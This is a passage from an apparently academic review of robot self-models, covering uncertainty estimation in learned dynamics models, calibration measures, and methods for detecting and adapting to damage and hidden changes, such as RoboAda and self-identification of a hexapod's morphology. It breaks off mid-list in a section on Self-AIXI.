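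Ensembles also take a lot of computation, because the agent has to train and run several networks. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, use one network and keep a probability distribution only over the weights of its last layer. This takes little more computation than an ordinary network. The distribution captures uncertainty about how the network combines its learned features, but not about the features themselves.

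| Method | Source of epistemic variance | What the agent does with it | Experience or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | Distance from recorded movements | Averages cost over possible outcomes | 17.5 seconds, real cart and pole |
| PETS | Disagreement between five networks | Averages reward over sampled futures | Under 100,000 steps on each of four simulated tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Disagreement between five heads on one network | Subtracts it from the reward | About an hour, real four-legged robot |
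| Infoprop | Disagreement between networks | Corrects predictions and stops imagined runs | 11 minutes, real unicycle robot |
| Bayesian last layer | Distribution over the last layer's weights | Leaves the use to the planner | Prediction on 18 simulated systems and data from a real robot |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ too much. PILCO's 17.5 seconds is remarkable, but a cart and pole has only four state variables, while the model of ANYmal has 45.

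### Measuring calibration

A model can rank its errors correctly and still get their size wrong, so researchers use several measures. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) applied these measures to the trained model that Li and colleagues released, using 20 separate stretches of walking.

**Rank correlation** measures whether larger uncertainty goes with larger error. Over 100 predicted steps, or two seconds, Singh found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two. Errors usually grow with time, so a step counter would also correlate with them, but disagreement correlated more strongly.

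**Coverage** is the share of real outcomes that fall within a stated range. If errors follow a normal distribution and the model is calibrated, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, 4.6% of outcomes fell within that range for the released model.

The **error-to-spread ratio** divides the average absolute error by the average standard deviation. It should be 0.80 rather than 1, because the average absolute error of a normal distribution is 0.80 times its standard deviation. The released model's ratio was about ten times too high even for a single step.

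The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) combines accuracy and spread in one number, where lower is better:

CRPS = average |draw − outcome| − ½ × average |draw − another draw|

The first term rewards predictions close to the outcome, and the second keeps the model from predicting too little spread. The table gives the score in degrees for three predictions of the elbow angle, each treated as a normal distribution.

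| Prediction | Elbow ends at 30° | Elbow ends at 40° |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 32°, variance 17.4 (all five networks) | 1.35 | 5.73 |
| Mean 32°, variance 1 (disagreement ignored) | 1.45 | 7.44 |
| Mean 30°, variance 1 (fifth network left out) | 0.23 | 9.44 |

Leaving out the fifth network gives the best score if that network was wrong and the worst if it was right. Brunzema and colleagues use CRPS for training as well as testing. The usual training score penalises the square of each error, so one bad reading can inflate the noise estimate, whereas the penalty in CRPS grows only in proportion to the error.

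Li and colleagues had reported that disagreement closely follows the trend of the error, and called it a trust metric. Singh's rank correlation supports the first claim, but whether disagreement is enough for trust depends on how it is used. When it is used as a penalty, a hand-tuned λ can absorb a constant error of scale, but a precision acts directly as a weight, so the error remains. Singh had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step to match the real errors, so a robot that combined the uncorrected prediction with a sensor reading would give the prediction about 44 times too much weight (6.6 squared).

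The released model does well on the calibration test because it ranks its errors correctly, but it would still be a poor source of precision. No single correction would fix it, because the correction factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. Singh fitted a separate correction for each prediction length, which restored coverage within one standard deviation. But very large errors were too common, so coverage within two standard deviations at 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%.

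A model that is well calibrated on average may also be badly calibrated in rare, dangerous situations, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns. For example, a walking robot could have accurate error bars on 99 steps out of 100 but be far too confident in its predictions whenever it stumbles.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

The networks in an ensemble can share an error, as the 2006 robot's body models could. Five networks might be trained on elbow angles between 0 and 90 degrees, where each one-degree command moves the joint one degree. If the elbow has a stop at 100 degrees that it never reached in training, all five may predict that it will move to 120 when commanded to. Their predictions would then be nearly identical, but each would be wrong by about 20 degrees.

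The networks' design can make this more likely. In the model that Li and colleagues released, the heads share 89% of each member's parameters, so their predictions can differ only in how each head uses the shared part's output. Singh trained five fully separate networks, and three in a wider test. In that test, the error-to-spread ratio at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8, but coverage reached only 48%, even with each network following its own predictions.

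Separate networks still use the same sensors. According to *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a quantity that a model cannot infer from its inputs appears as irreducible noise, as slack in a motor's gears can. If a motor weakens as it heats up and no sensor measures its temperature, all the networks may learn the same average strength. Their predictions will then agree even when the motor is hot and the predictions are wrong.

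The noise estimate can fail separately. The heads in Li and colleagues' model predicted very little noise, which the researchers took as a sign that the environment was nearly deterministic. Singh found another explanation in the code. Training draws a sample from each prediction and penalises its squared distance from the real outcome, which on average equals

squared error + noise variance

The model can always reduce this sum by lowering its noise variance, whatever the real noise is. The formula that PETS uses prevents this, because dividing by a tiny variance greatly increases the penalty for any error. In the released model, the predicted noise, which the policy never used, was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

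### Errors that build up

If the error in a prediction grows by 5% at each step, an error of 0.1 degrees becomes about 13 degrees after 100 steps.

Training a model on chains of its own predictions can make its long predictions more accurate. Singh compared models trained this way with models trained on single steps from real states. When predicting 368 steps ahead, the single-step models had 5.9 times the error and did worse in all ten recorded walks. When predicting one step ahead, they were slightly better on short stretches of data. Brunzema and colleagues also found that training over many steps improved long predictions.

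Even when a model predicts well over many steps, its uncertainty should grow with its error. The released version of Li and colleagues' model averages its five heads' predictions after every step and feeds that average back to all of them, which discards the disagreement that has built up. When Singh let each head follow its own predictions, as in the version of PETS where particles keep their networks, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Frauenknecht and colleagues found the opposite problem when particles switched networks at random. On a simple random walk, the predicted runs spread out far more than the real ones. So the same ensemble can be overconfident or underconfident over long runs, depending on how the agent carries its predictions forward.

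Models that predict from images usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that when such a model starts from an unfamiliar state, its imagined run can drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then shrinks while the gap between the imagined body and the real one stays large. If the familiar states belong to successful behaviour, the model also predicts too much reward. It might therefore predict, with high confidence, that a robot about to fall will run normally. Their comparison ensemble, which predicted joint and body measurements directly, became unstable in unfamiliar states, but its uncertainty rose with its error, so an agent can detect that kind of failure.

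### When a model of one's own movement pays off

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' forward model had no uncertainty estimate, but their experiments show when learning such a self-model is worthwhile. In simulation, its advantage over model-free learning grew with the number of joints when data were scarce. They also tested a real four-legged robot with 12 motors, using 6,000 recorded states. The policy trained in the self-model did 3,000% better than the model-free one. This percentage exaggerates the difference, because the model-free robot never managed to walk forward and its score was close to zero.

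The self-model was also reusable. After learning to walk inside it, a simulated robot learned to jump without collecting new data. The researchers supplied the true reward for each task, so the agent had to learn only how its body moves. A model of one's own movement is therefore most useful to an agent with many joints, little data and several tasks. The authors suggest that simple organisms with few tasks can do without one, and that the advantage of having one may have contributed to the origin of self-awareness. The experiments are weak evidence for this idea about self-awareness because they covered only six simulated bodies and one real one.

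These robots received joint positions and speeds as separate numbers. With a camera, the agent's body is mixed in with everything else in view. Nunes, Dehban and colleagues wanted an agent to separate the two without labels, and Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, relied on the fact that an agent can predict its own movement from its planned commands much more easily than it can predict the rest of the scene. Their method works as follows:

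1. A network converts a few images into a list of features and splits it into a large "scene" part and a small "agent" part.
2. A second network predicts how the agent part will change, given the planned commands. The scene part stays as it was.
3. A third network combines the two parts into a predicted future image.
4. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real images.

Because the agent part is small, the second network can represent only the most predictable changes, which are usually the robot's own. The separation can also change when the robot uses an object. When the simulated robot picked up a hammer, the model predicted the hammer's movement along with the arm's. When it opened a door, the door stayed almost still in the predicted images, because its movement didn't depend consistently on the commands.

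Adding this prediction task to a model-free method improved results on 21 of 26 simulated tasks and made none worse. Making the agent part larger hurt performance, possibly because that part began to include the scene. The method learns a boundary based on predictability rather than anatomy, so a shadow that always follows the arm would presumably end up in the agent part too. Because training uses a plain squared error, the agent learns to distinguish its body from the scene but not to estimate how well it can predict that body.

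### Is a model of joint angles a self-model?

The ensemble that Li and colleagues trained, by contrast, estimates uncertainty but does not distinguish the robot from its surroundings. Of the 45 numbers in its state, 36 are the positions, speeds and torques of the robot's joints. The other nine describe how the robot's main body moves and which way is down. The state includes no external objects. The model predicts the robot's body, but no variable identifies that body as the robot's own, so the same program could learn a crane's movements from recordings of a crane.

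The designers of such a model have already separated body from world by choosing the sensors. The Mini Wheelbot's learned model, for example, predicts only the robot's physical state, and ordinary geometry then gives the track's position relative to the robot. One could argue that such a model is about a body but not a self, because the agent has nothing to contrast the body with, and Ego-Foresight shows that a network can learn such a contrast. But adding a label inside the network to distinguish body from world would not make the Mini Wheelbot's predictions any more about the robot.

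I think the model counts as a self-model under the working definition because the readings come from a particular body and the commands move that same body. A copied arm model counts for the same reason. The model also meets the content test for actions, because it predicts what a command will do. But it doesn't meet Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's requirement for a sense of agency, because it doesn't represent the robot as the author of the command.

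The list of joints makes the uncertainty seem more purely about the self than it is. A foot's next position depends on the floor as well as the leg, so disagreement may rise because of ice or a loose knee, and the model has no separate variable for either. The experimenter would still need to check the cause by changing the body and the surroundings one at a time.

The definition also requires that the system itself hold the model. Li and colleagues' policy takes in joint readings, body movement and the commanded speed, but neither the ensemble's predictions nor its disagreement. After training, the robot can walk without the ensemble, and changing the disagreement would not affect how it walks. The Mini Wheelbot's model runs on a computing cluster, which sends back a finished policy. In both cases, uncertainty about the body influenced the policy during training but plays no part while the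 robot moves. A PETS agent, by contrast, uses its ensemble to choose every action, so a change in the disagreement could change its next command.

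## Adjusting to damage and hidden changes under uncertainty

If a gear strips, or a robot picks up something heavier than it looks, the networks in its ensemble may all be wrong together, because they learned before the change. The robot then has to do four things:

1. Notice that its predictions are failing.
2. Work out whether its body or its surroundings changed.
3. Revise its model.
4. Act cautiously until the revised model is reliable.

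In many experiments, people do part of this work. When Hu, Lin and Lipson fitted an arm with a bent link, for example, they started the retraining themselves.

### Noticing that predictions fail

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) built agents that start retraining automatically. They use DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns one model of the body and its surroundings and trains the policy inside that model. At each step, the model predicts the next 15 states and rewards. A program later compares these predictions with what happened and averages the errors. If the average error for states or for rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the agent starts retraining both the model and the policy, using only data from after the change.

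Measuring an error against its usual spread resembles weighting it by precision. An error 2 degrees above its recent mean triggers retraining if the errors' standard deviation is normally 0.5 degrees, but not if it is normally 1 degree.

In one test, the researchers halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint in a simulated two-legged walker that had already learned to walk. It lost its balance, its reward predictions failed and retraining began. Within about two minutes of simulated time it was back on its feet, though it still tripped occasionally. In another test, they cut the top speed of three motors in one hind leg of a simulated ANYmal to a third. The robot's gait steadied in nine runs, after four minutes on average, but in another run the training never settled.

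The method can miss changes that affect only one part of the robot, because it averages prediction error over all the state variables. When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a physical model car, it sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The error in its predicted turning speed rose sharply, but the average error hardly moved. The car retrained anyway because the program also monitors reward. Slow wear might escape both checks, since the recent mean would rise along with the error.

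Domberg and Schildbach assume that where the model predicts badly, the policy is unreliable too, because both learned from the same data. On this assumption, the prediction error is a rough measure of how far the agent can trust its actions, which is close to the estimate in Deane's account. But the agent gets this measure only after it has acted, and uses it only to decide whether to learn, not to move more carefully in the meantime. They call this a serious safety concern, because a reinforcement-learning agent has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. They suggest that a damaged inspection robot in a factory might learn just enough to reach a safe spot and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet would have to keep trying.

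### Did the body change, or the surroundings?

The model car also started retraining when the researchers moved it from simulation to a real track. The program responds to a damaged joint, slippery wheels and an unfamiliar track in the same way, without identifying the cause.

Animals have a partial solution. As *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) explains, their nervous systems send a copy of each motor command, or of its predicted effects, to the sensory areas. The brain uses this copy to cancel the sensations the movement should cause, so any that remain are more likely to come from outside. Damage undermines this inference because if a muscle suddenly weakens, for example, the prediction is wrong and the mismatch looks like the effect of an outside force.

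An error's duration and location are both clues to its cause. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a model that adapts to its errors on fast and slow timescales. The researchers tested it on simulated robots with passing disturbances, lasting changes, changes that later reversed and slow drift, and measured the error for each body part separately. Even at the last predicted step, the model's error was lower than the strongest competing model's on every part, and at least 16% lower on 29 of 31. Measuring errors separately would have made the socks easier to detect, but it wouldn't have shown whether the cause was in the robot or the ground.

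A more direct approach is to simulate possible bodies and see which one moves like the robot. Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, did this for a six-legged robot with three links in each leg. The only sensor they used was an inexpensive inertial unit on the main body, which measures how the body tilts and turns. If the tilt fluctuates by more than 5 degrees within half a second, and this continues for two seconds, the program reports damage. It then looks for the missing parts:

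1. It describes each candidate body by 18 ones and zeros, one for each link. If a link is missing, every link beyond it must be missing too, which leaves 4,096 possible bodies.
2. It simulates ten candidates walking with the robot's normal gait.
3. It filters out fast vibrations and compares each candidate's tilting and turning with the recording from the real robot.
4. It keeps the better half of the candidates, replaces the rest with mixtures and random variations, and repeats this for 20 generations.

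Farghdani and colleagues use a single recording of the normal gait, rather than new test movements like the 2006 starfish robot's, because random movements could damage the robot further.

The program identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests, taking a little under ten minutes each time. It was right in all 14 tests with two damaged legs, but in only two of the four tests with one damaged leg. In the two failures, it also identified a healthy leg as damaged, and that leg steps at the same time as the damaged one. Its estimates of how much of a leg was missing were unreliable, partly because a leg that doesn't reach the ground hardly affects the body's tilt.

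The researchers repeated the search ten times for each test. With two legs disabled on a slope of sand and rock, all ten searches found one leg missing completely and the other missing its last two links. The expected answer was that both legs were missing completely. As with the starfish robot's body models, agreement didn't mean the answer was right. The candidates differ only in their links, so the program can't attribute a strange tilt to the ground. The trial on the slope doesn't show whether the program would have recognized a healthy robot there as healthy.

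In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026) avoid even that one recording, since driving a damaged vehicle to collect data is risky. An outside monitoring system describes the damage in words, such as a punctured front tyre, and a forward model uses the description to predict how the vehicle will move. The model's average error was about a third that of a similar model trained only on healthy vehicles. Most of this improvement probably came from training on damaged vehicles and from the vehicle's recent motion, rather than from the description. When the researchers told the model that vehicles with a broken axle were undamaged, its error rose only from 0.28 to 0.29.

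### Calibrating against a known force

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner way to separate body from surroundings. An architected material gets its properties from a designed internal structure, such as a lattice. The paper's soft robot wrist contains six plastic lattice cylinders, and a camera inside it measures how they deform. A network estimates the force on the wrist from this deformation. If someone cuts a cylinder, the same force bends it further, so the network's estimate is too high.

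The lattice makes damage easy to describe because each strut is either intact or cut. The researchers listed 54 places where a cylinder could be cut or melted and trained a network to predict force from the deformation and the damage. They picked 30 representative damage states. After new damage, the robot applies known forces, and a program finds the weighted sum of the 30 predictions that best fits those forces. For a single cylinder, this takes 37 seconds, including 30 seconds to collect data, and it reduced the squared error by 87% on average.

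The outside force is known during this calibration, either from a separate sensor or from lifting a reference weight, so any remaining mismatch must come from the wrist. In a test of the whole wrist, a robot arm used the wrist's force estimates to follow a curved surface. It stayed in contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after the researchers had burned one cylinder, cut another and recalibrated. Without recalibration, it lost contact with the surface before the end of the path.

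The wrist also has to recalibrate its self-model after a repair, because the repair changes the body again. When the researchers glued five cut cylinders back together, three became stiffer than when new and two became softer.

The program sets the 30 weights to whatever values make the sum fit. They aren't degrees of belief in different kinds of damage, and none has a variance attached. The wrist revises its self-model in under a minute without estimating how reliable the revision is.

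### RoboAda: weighing possible bodies

A robot at work rarely has a reference weight, and a camera can't show that a mug is full or a motor is worn. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) address such hidden changes in robots run by large pretrained policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of planned movements, called a chunk. They argue that after a hidden change the plan is usually still right and only the commands are wrong. If an arm now moves half as far as it should, the planned path still leads to the right place, but the arm needs larger commands to follow it.

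RoboAda therefore leaves the policy frozen, meaning that its weights never change, and corrects the commands:

1. The robot carries out a chunk of movements and records its own motion.
2. An inverse-dynamics model, trained on the unchanged robot, calculates which commands that robot would have needed to produce this motion. These are the labels.
3. Three hypotheses about the body each predict the labels from the commands that the robot actually sent.
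4. The hypotheses that predicted better gain weight, and the program refits them to the new labels.
5. For the next chunk, the program picks the commands with the smallest expected squared error between planned and actual motion.

For example, if the robot sends a command of 1 and moves half as far as it should, the label is 0.5. The robot needs no reward or human feedback to obtain it. The program keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each axis, meaning each direction in which the hand can move or turn:

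| Hypothesis | Predicted label for command x | A change it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | x | None |
| Scaled and shifted | gain × x + offset | A weak motor or a constant push |
| State-dependent | gain × x + an offset that varies with the robot's state | A load that appears when the gripper closes |

Precision enters when the program fits a hypothesis. Suppose the robot starts with a gain of 1 and a precision of 4 on that belief. It then sends 16 commands of 1 and gets 16 labels of 0.5. If the labels have a noise variance of 0.25, each also has a precision of 4, and the new gain is

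(4 × 1 + 16 × 4 × 0.5) ÷ (4 + 16 × 4) = 0.53

If the noise variance is 4, each label has a precision of only 0.25, and the same labels give a gain of 0.75. RoboAda estimates this noise while the robot works. The robot therefore has an estimate of how reliable the evidence about its own body is, and uses it to set how far to revise its self-model.

Each hypothesis has to predict a label before the program fits it to that label, so a flexible hypothesis can't gain weight by fitting noise afterwards. The program adds up this evidence on a logarithmic scale and discounts the old total by 40% with each chunk. If there are only two hypotheses, starting at even odds, and each chunk adds 1.2 in favour of a weaker body, the odds on the weaker body rise to 3.3 to 1, then 6.8 to 1 and 10.5 to 1, and level off at about 20 to 1, a weight of 0.95. Because steady evidence of this strength never makes the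 robot certain, its estimate can still shift back if the motor recovers.

### How uncertainty changes the command

In a simplified case, the planned motion is 1 and the robot suspects that its gain has fallen to 0.5. There are only two hypotheses, unchanged and weaker, and no offset. The command with the smallest expected squared error is

planned motion × sum of (weight × gain) ÷ sum of (weight × (gain² + gain variance))

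The unchanged body has a gain of 1 and no variance. With even weights and a variance of 0.05 on the weaker body's gain, the command is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.05)) = 0.75 ÷ 0.65 = 1.15

The table shows how the command changes as the robot becomes more certain.

| Weight on the weaker body | Variance of its gain | Command | Motion if the arm is weaker | Motion if the arm is unchanged |
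|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With even weights, a command of 2 would be right for a weak arm but would move a healthy one twice as far as planned. The expected squared error of that command is 0.6, compared with 0.135 for a command of 1.15. The robot accepts falling short for a few chunks to avoid a large overshoot.

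In this small version of the control test, the robot's uncertainty about its own strength changes how it moves. At a weight of 0.95, raising the variance from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the command from 1.77 to 1.57, although the planned motion, the estimated gain and the weights stay the same.

If the robot considered only the weaker body, the command would be the full correction of 2 multiplied by gain² ÷ (gain² + variance). A variance of 0.25 would bring the command back down to the planned 1, and a larger variance would lower it further, so a robot that is very unsure of its strength moves less than planned. The hypothesis that its body is unchanged pulls the command back towards the plan.

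### What the uncertainty adds

Zhang and colleagues tested RoboAda in simulation with five frozen policies and eleven hidden changes, including weak joints, delayed commands and a downward force of 35 newtons on the hand while it held an object. RoboAda raised the average success rate from 27.8% to 62.9%. When the change was a simple scaling, shift or delay, it closed 91% of the gap between the frozen policy and a version given the true values.

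They also compared it with seven other adaptation methods, all using the same labels, none of which keeps an explicit estimate of uncertainty about the body. The table gives success rates for one of the policies, Cosmos Policy, with four of these methods.

| Method | How it adapts | Hidden changes | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | It doesn't | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | Updates a linear layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |
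| RMA-style | Infers the situation from recent history | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| ALRA | Fits a single scale and shift | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | Updates a network using the latest labels | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | Weighs three hypotheses | 69.6% | 95.0% |

GrBAL, the best of the seven on hidden changes, made an unchanged robot perform considerably worse. ALRA did no harm to an unchanged robot, which shows that a method can avoid this problem without estimating uncertainty, but ALRA recovered much less when something had changed. Because these methods differ in several ways, the table can't show how much of RoboAda's lead comes from estimating uncertainty.

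A narrower experiment does. Zhang and colleagues ran RoboAda with only one of the adjustable hypotheses at a time:

| Condition | Frozen policy | Scaled and shifted only | State-dependent only | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven hidden changes | 26.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Random noise in the commands | 58.9% | 50.9% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| A single push | 44.0% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

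Weighing several hypotheses gave no advantage over using one when the robot's body had changed, but it helped when the body was unchanged and its motion was noisy. With a single adjustable hypothesis, the robot adapted to the noise as if its body had changed, and did worse than with no adaptation. With three hypotheses, the weights stayed nearly even under noise, which kept the corrections small. Here, uncertainty mainly helped by preventing unnecessary revisions to the robot's self-model.

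It can still lower success rates, by at most 4 percentage points across the main tests. When nothing had changed, success stayed at 95.0% for Cosmos Policy but fell from 86.3% to 82.5% for another policy, Fast-WAM.

RoboAda's estimates were also accurate. When the researchers scaled the commands by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, the fitted gain reached the true value within four to six chunks, and when they left the commands unchanged, it stayed at 1. This is good evidence about the estimate, but the calibration test concerns its variance. The method also does not do well on anticipation, because the weights change only after the labels arrive. RoboAda has not yet run on a real robot, where the sensing behind the labels would be noisier.

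### Is a carried load part of the body?

Zhang and colleagues define the robot's body as its actuators, its controller and any load it carries, because together these turn commands into motion. In one test they made every movable object 100 times heavier without changing its appearance. Cosmos Policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and RoboAda raised it to 76.5%. In the fitted hypotheses, the extra weight appeared as a downward offset that began when the gripper closed.

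This definition makes sense for control. A heavy mug moves with the hand and changes how the arm responds, so the robot has to compensate for the mug's weight as it would for added weight in its own forearm. The agent in *Ego-Foresight* similarly predicted a hammer's movement along with the arm's.

But the definition also covers things outside the robot. One of the eleven changes was a constant downward force of 20 newtons on the hand. RoboAda treats this force, like a weak motor, as a change in how the robot responds to commands. The labels show only that commands and motion no longer match.

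Timing helps, because an offset that starts when the gripper closes and ends when it opens probably comes from the object. But another of the simulated faults, an error in the controller's compensation for gravity, also occurred only during a grasp, so timing alone cannot distinguish it from a heavy object. The robot could tell them apart by picking up something of known weight, as Avtges and colleagues' wrist can. If the offset is wrong for that object too, the fault is in the robot.

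RoboAda therefore passes the content test for the robot's actions, since its uncertainty is about what the robot's own commands will do. It passes only partly for the body, because the same variance covers the arm, the mug and anything pressing on either. A robot that only has to put the mug on a shelf doesn't need to distinguish the effects of the arm from those of the load. The distinction matters once the robot puts the mug down, because a worn motor will still affect its movements after the load is gone.

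### Recovery without an explicit body model

A robot can recover from damage without finding out what is wrong with it, so recovery does not prove that it has a self-model. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed this with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Before deployment, a program spent about two weeks simulating the healthy body. It built a map of some 13,000 gaits, which differ in how much each leg touches the ground, and recorded the simulated speed of each.

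After damage, the robot tries a promising gait and measures its speed. A Gaussian process then corrects the map, with the largest corrections for the gaits most similar to the one it tried. Suppose gait A has a predicted speed of 0.30 metres per second but manages only 0.05. Gait B is very similar, with a correlation of 0.8 and a predicted speed of 0.28, while gait C is unrelated, with a predicted speed of 0.22. If measurement noise is negligible, the new prediction for B is

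0.28 + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.30) = 0.08

and the prediction for C doesn't change. The robot tries C next. If C reaches 0.21, the search ends, because this is more than 90% of the best speed that the map still predicts.

The real robot took a median of about one minute and eight trials to recover from damage such as a missing or unpowered leg. Its new gaits were three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged body. The method also worked for 14 kinds of damage to an eight-jointed arm and for walking on slopes.

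This robot estimates its uncertainty about how fast each gait will be. It never learns that a leg is missing, and it would correct the map in the same way if the floor were slippery. Uncertainty makes it more willing to try a gait, which is the opposite of the effect in RoboAda. One could call the map a self-model in a broad sense because it predicts the robot's own behaviour, but it isn't a model of the body, and the robot doesn't revise the simulated body from which the map came. This is enough for walking, but it would not have helped the soft wrist, which needs a model of its own deformation to sense force.

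Policies that respond to their own recent history don't have to make any explicit prediction. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The policy gets no description of the robot's body. It chooses each action based on a long record of what the robot has sensed and done, which can extend back through earlier falls.

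The researchers tested real robots that had no separate step for diagnosing damage. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again within two to three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began to walk on its knees with large swings of the thighs. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it switched from rolling to walking, and it went back to rolling when they unlocked them.

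Liu and colleagues also compared the long-memory policy with one that had only a short memory but received exact information about each body. On ten unfamiliar simulated robots, the long-memory policy covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, and the other covered 78%. In this test, a long record of the robot's own movement helped more than a correct description of its body.

The policy may still contain some kind of self-model. When Liu and colleagues ran it on four simulated humanoids, its internal activity started out similar for all four but separated within five seconds into one cluster for each body. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) warns that a system can use its own actions to make predictions without storing them in a readable form. The paper counts something as self-representation only if it improves prediction, is readable and persists. The clusters suggest that information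 about the body is readable, but they don't show that the policy uses it. An experimenter could test this by giving a healthy robot the stored history of a three-legged one. If the healthy robot began to limp, the policy would be relying on what its memory contains about its body.

Even that result would not establish self-precision. The policy outputs actions and an estimate of future reward, but no variance for what its body will do, so an experimenter has no explicit uncertainty to change. RoboAda's recovery is less dramatic and has so far been shown only in simulation, but it is better evidence for self-precision because an experimenter can change only its variance and the next command changes as a result.

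## Agents that predict their own actions and errors

Most of the robots described so far predict what their bodies will do, but an agent can also predict other things about itself. A robot about to reach for a cup might predict that it will use its left hand (its next action), that it will succeed eight times out of ten (its future competence), and that its forecast of where the cup ends up will be 3 cm off (the error of its own model). These predictions are separate, since the robot may be certain that it will use its left hand and still expect to drop the cup, or it may succeed reliably with a poor model because it corrects the reach as it goes.

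### Predicting where one's own model will fail

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues built an agent that imitates an infant at play by predicting the errors of its own model and seeking them out. Its simulated body is a sphere with a camera, in a room 10 metres square with one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. It can roll, turn, and push or twist any object in view within 2 metres. It has no task and no external reward.

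Two networks learn at the same time. The first is a world-model. In the version that showed the richest behaviour, it receives images from before and after a movement and infers which action the agent took. In another version it predicts a compressed description of the next image. The second network predicts how large the world-model's loss, or training error, will be. Haber and colleagues call this second network a self-model, although it doesn't describe a body. The agent works as follows:

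1. The second network receives the last two images and a possible action. For each of the next T steps, it gives a probability for each size of loss.
2. A program calculates the expected loss at each step and adds these up to give the action a score.
3. The agent draws its action at random, favouring high scores.
4. The world-model trains on what happened, and the second network trains on the loss that the world-model actually had.

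The rule for choosing an action is

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × total expected loss)

where β is a constant that the designers set. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead and can either roll forward, with an expected loss of 0.2, or push a block, with an expected loss of 1.6. If β is 1, it pushes the block 80% of the time. Once the world-model has learned about pushing and the expected loss has dropped to 0.4, the agent pushes only 55% of the time.

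Losses several steps ahead also depend on what the agent does in the meantime. The second network therefore has to learn how the agent tends to act as well as its errors, though it never outputs a predicted next action.

At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and its loss fell as it learned how its own movement changed the view. Then the loss rose again because the agent had turned to objects, which are harder to predict. It eventually spent 61% of its time within reach of an object in view, compared with 0.4% for an agent that moved at random. With two objects in the room and a horizon of 40 steps, it later gathered both and played with them together. This stage didn't appear with a horizon of five steps, or in the version that predicted compressed images.

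The world-model also learned more from this experience. On difficult examples involving objects, it correctly identified the force the agent had applied in 51% of cases, compared with 42% for the world-model of the agent that moved at random. A simple classifier that used the model's visual features to tell 16 shapes apart was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% when it used features from the random agent's model.

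Haber and colleagues also froze the world-model's visual layers at random values, so the model could learn little. The agent still spent 48% of its time with objects, but it identified forces only 33% of the time. Predicted error was therefore enough to draw the agent to the objects, even when it could learn little from them.

Some errors never shrink. If the agent presses a block straight into the floor, the block stays still however hard it presses, so the agent can't tell from the images which force it used. The predicted loss stays high, which gives the agent a reason to keep pressing, as in the slipping-gear problem. Haber and colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting compressed images, but found it unclear whether this fully worked. They suggest instead rewarding learning progress, which is how fast the error falls.

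### Predicted error as predicted precision

This second network is the closest engineering match to the predicted precision of active inference. If it predicts a squared error of 4 for an action the agent hasn't taken, it has in effect predicted a precision of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. This conversion works for the version that predicts compressed images, because its loss is a squared distance. The other version's loss measures how poorly it predicts an action. That loss isn't a variance, but it also grows as the model becomes less reliable.

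An ensemble can also measure disagreement before a movement, but it can't detect an error that all its networks share. A network trained on actual losses can learn to predict such an error if the agent has met something similar before.

However, the predicted error only makes the agent more likely to choose an action, and the agent doesn't use it as a weight. The world-model's predictions play no direct part in choosing actions. The 2006 starfish robot used the disagreement between its body models in the same way.

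### Predicting one's own next move

Work on agents that predict their own actions comes mainly from the theory of ideal agents. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by comparing all possible sequences of future actions. No computer can run it exactly. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces this planning with a learned model of its own policy.

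*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that better predict its own actions. To choose a move, it does the following:

1. It considers each possible next action.
2. It predicts how the environment will respond.
3. It predicts what it will itself do after that, using the weighted candidates.
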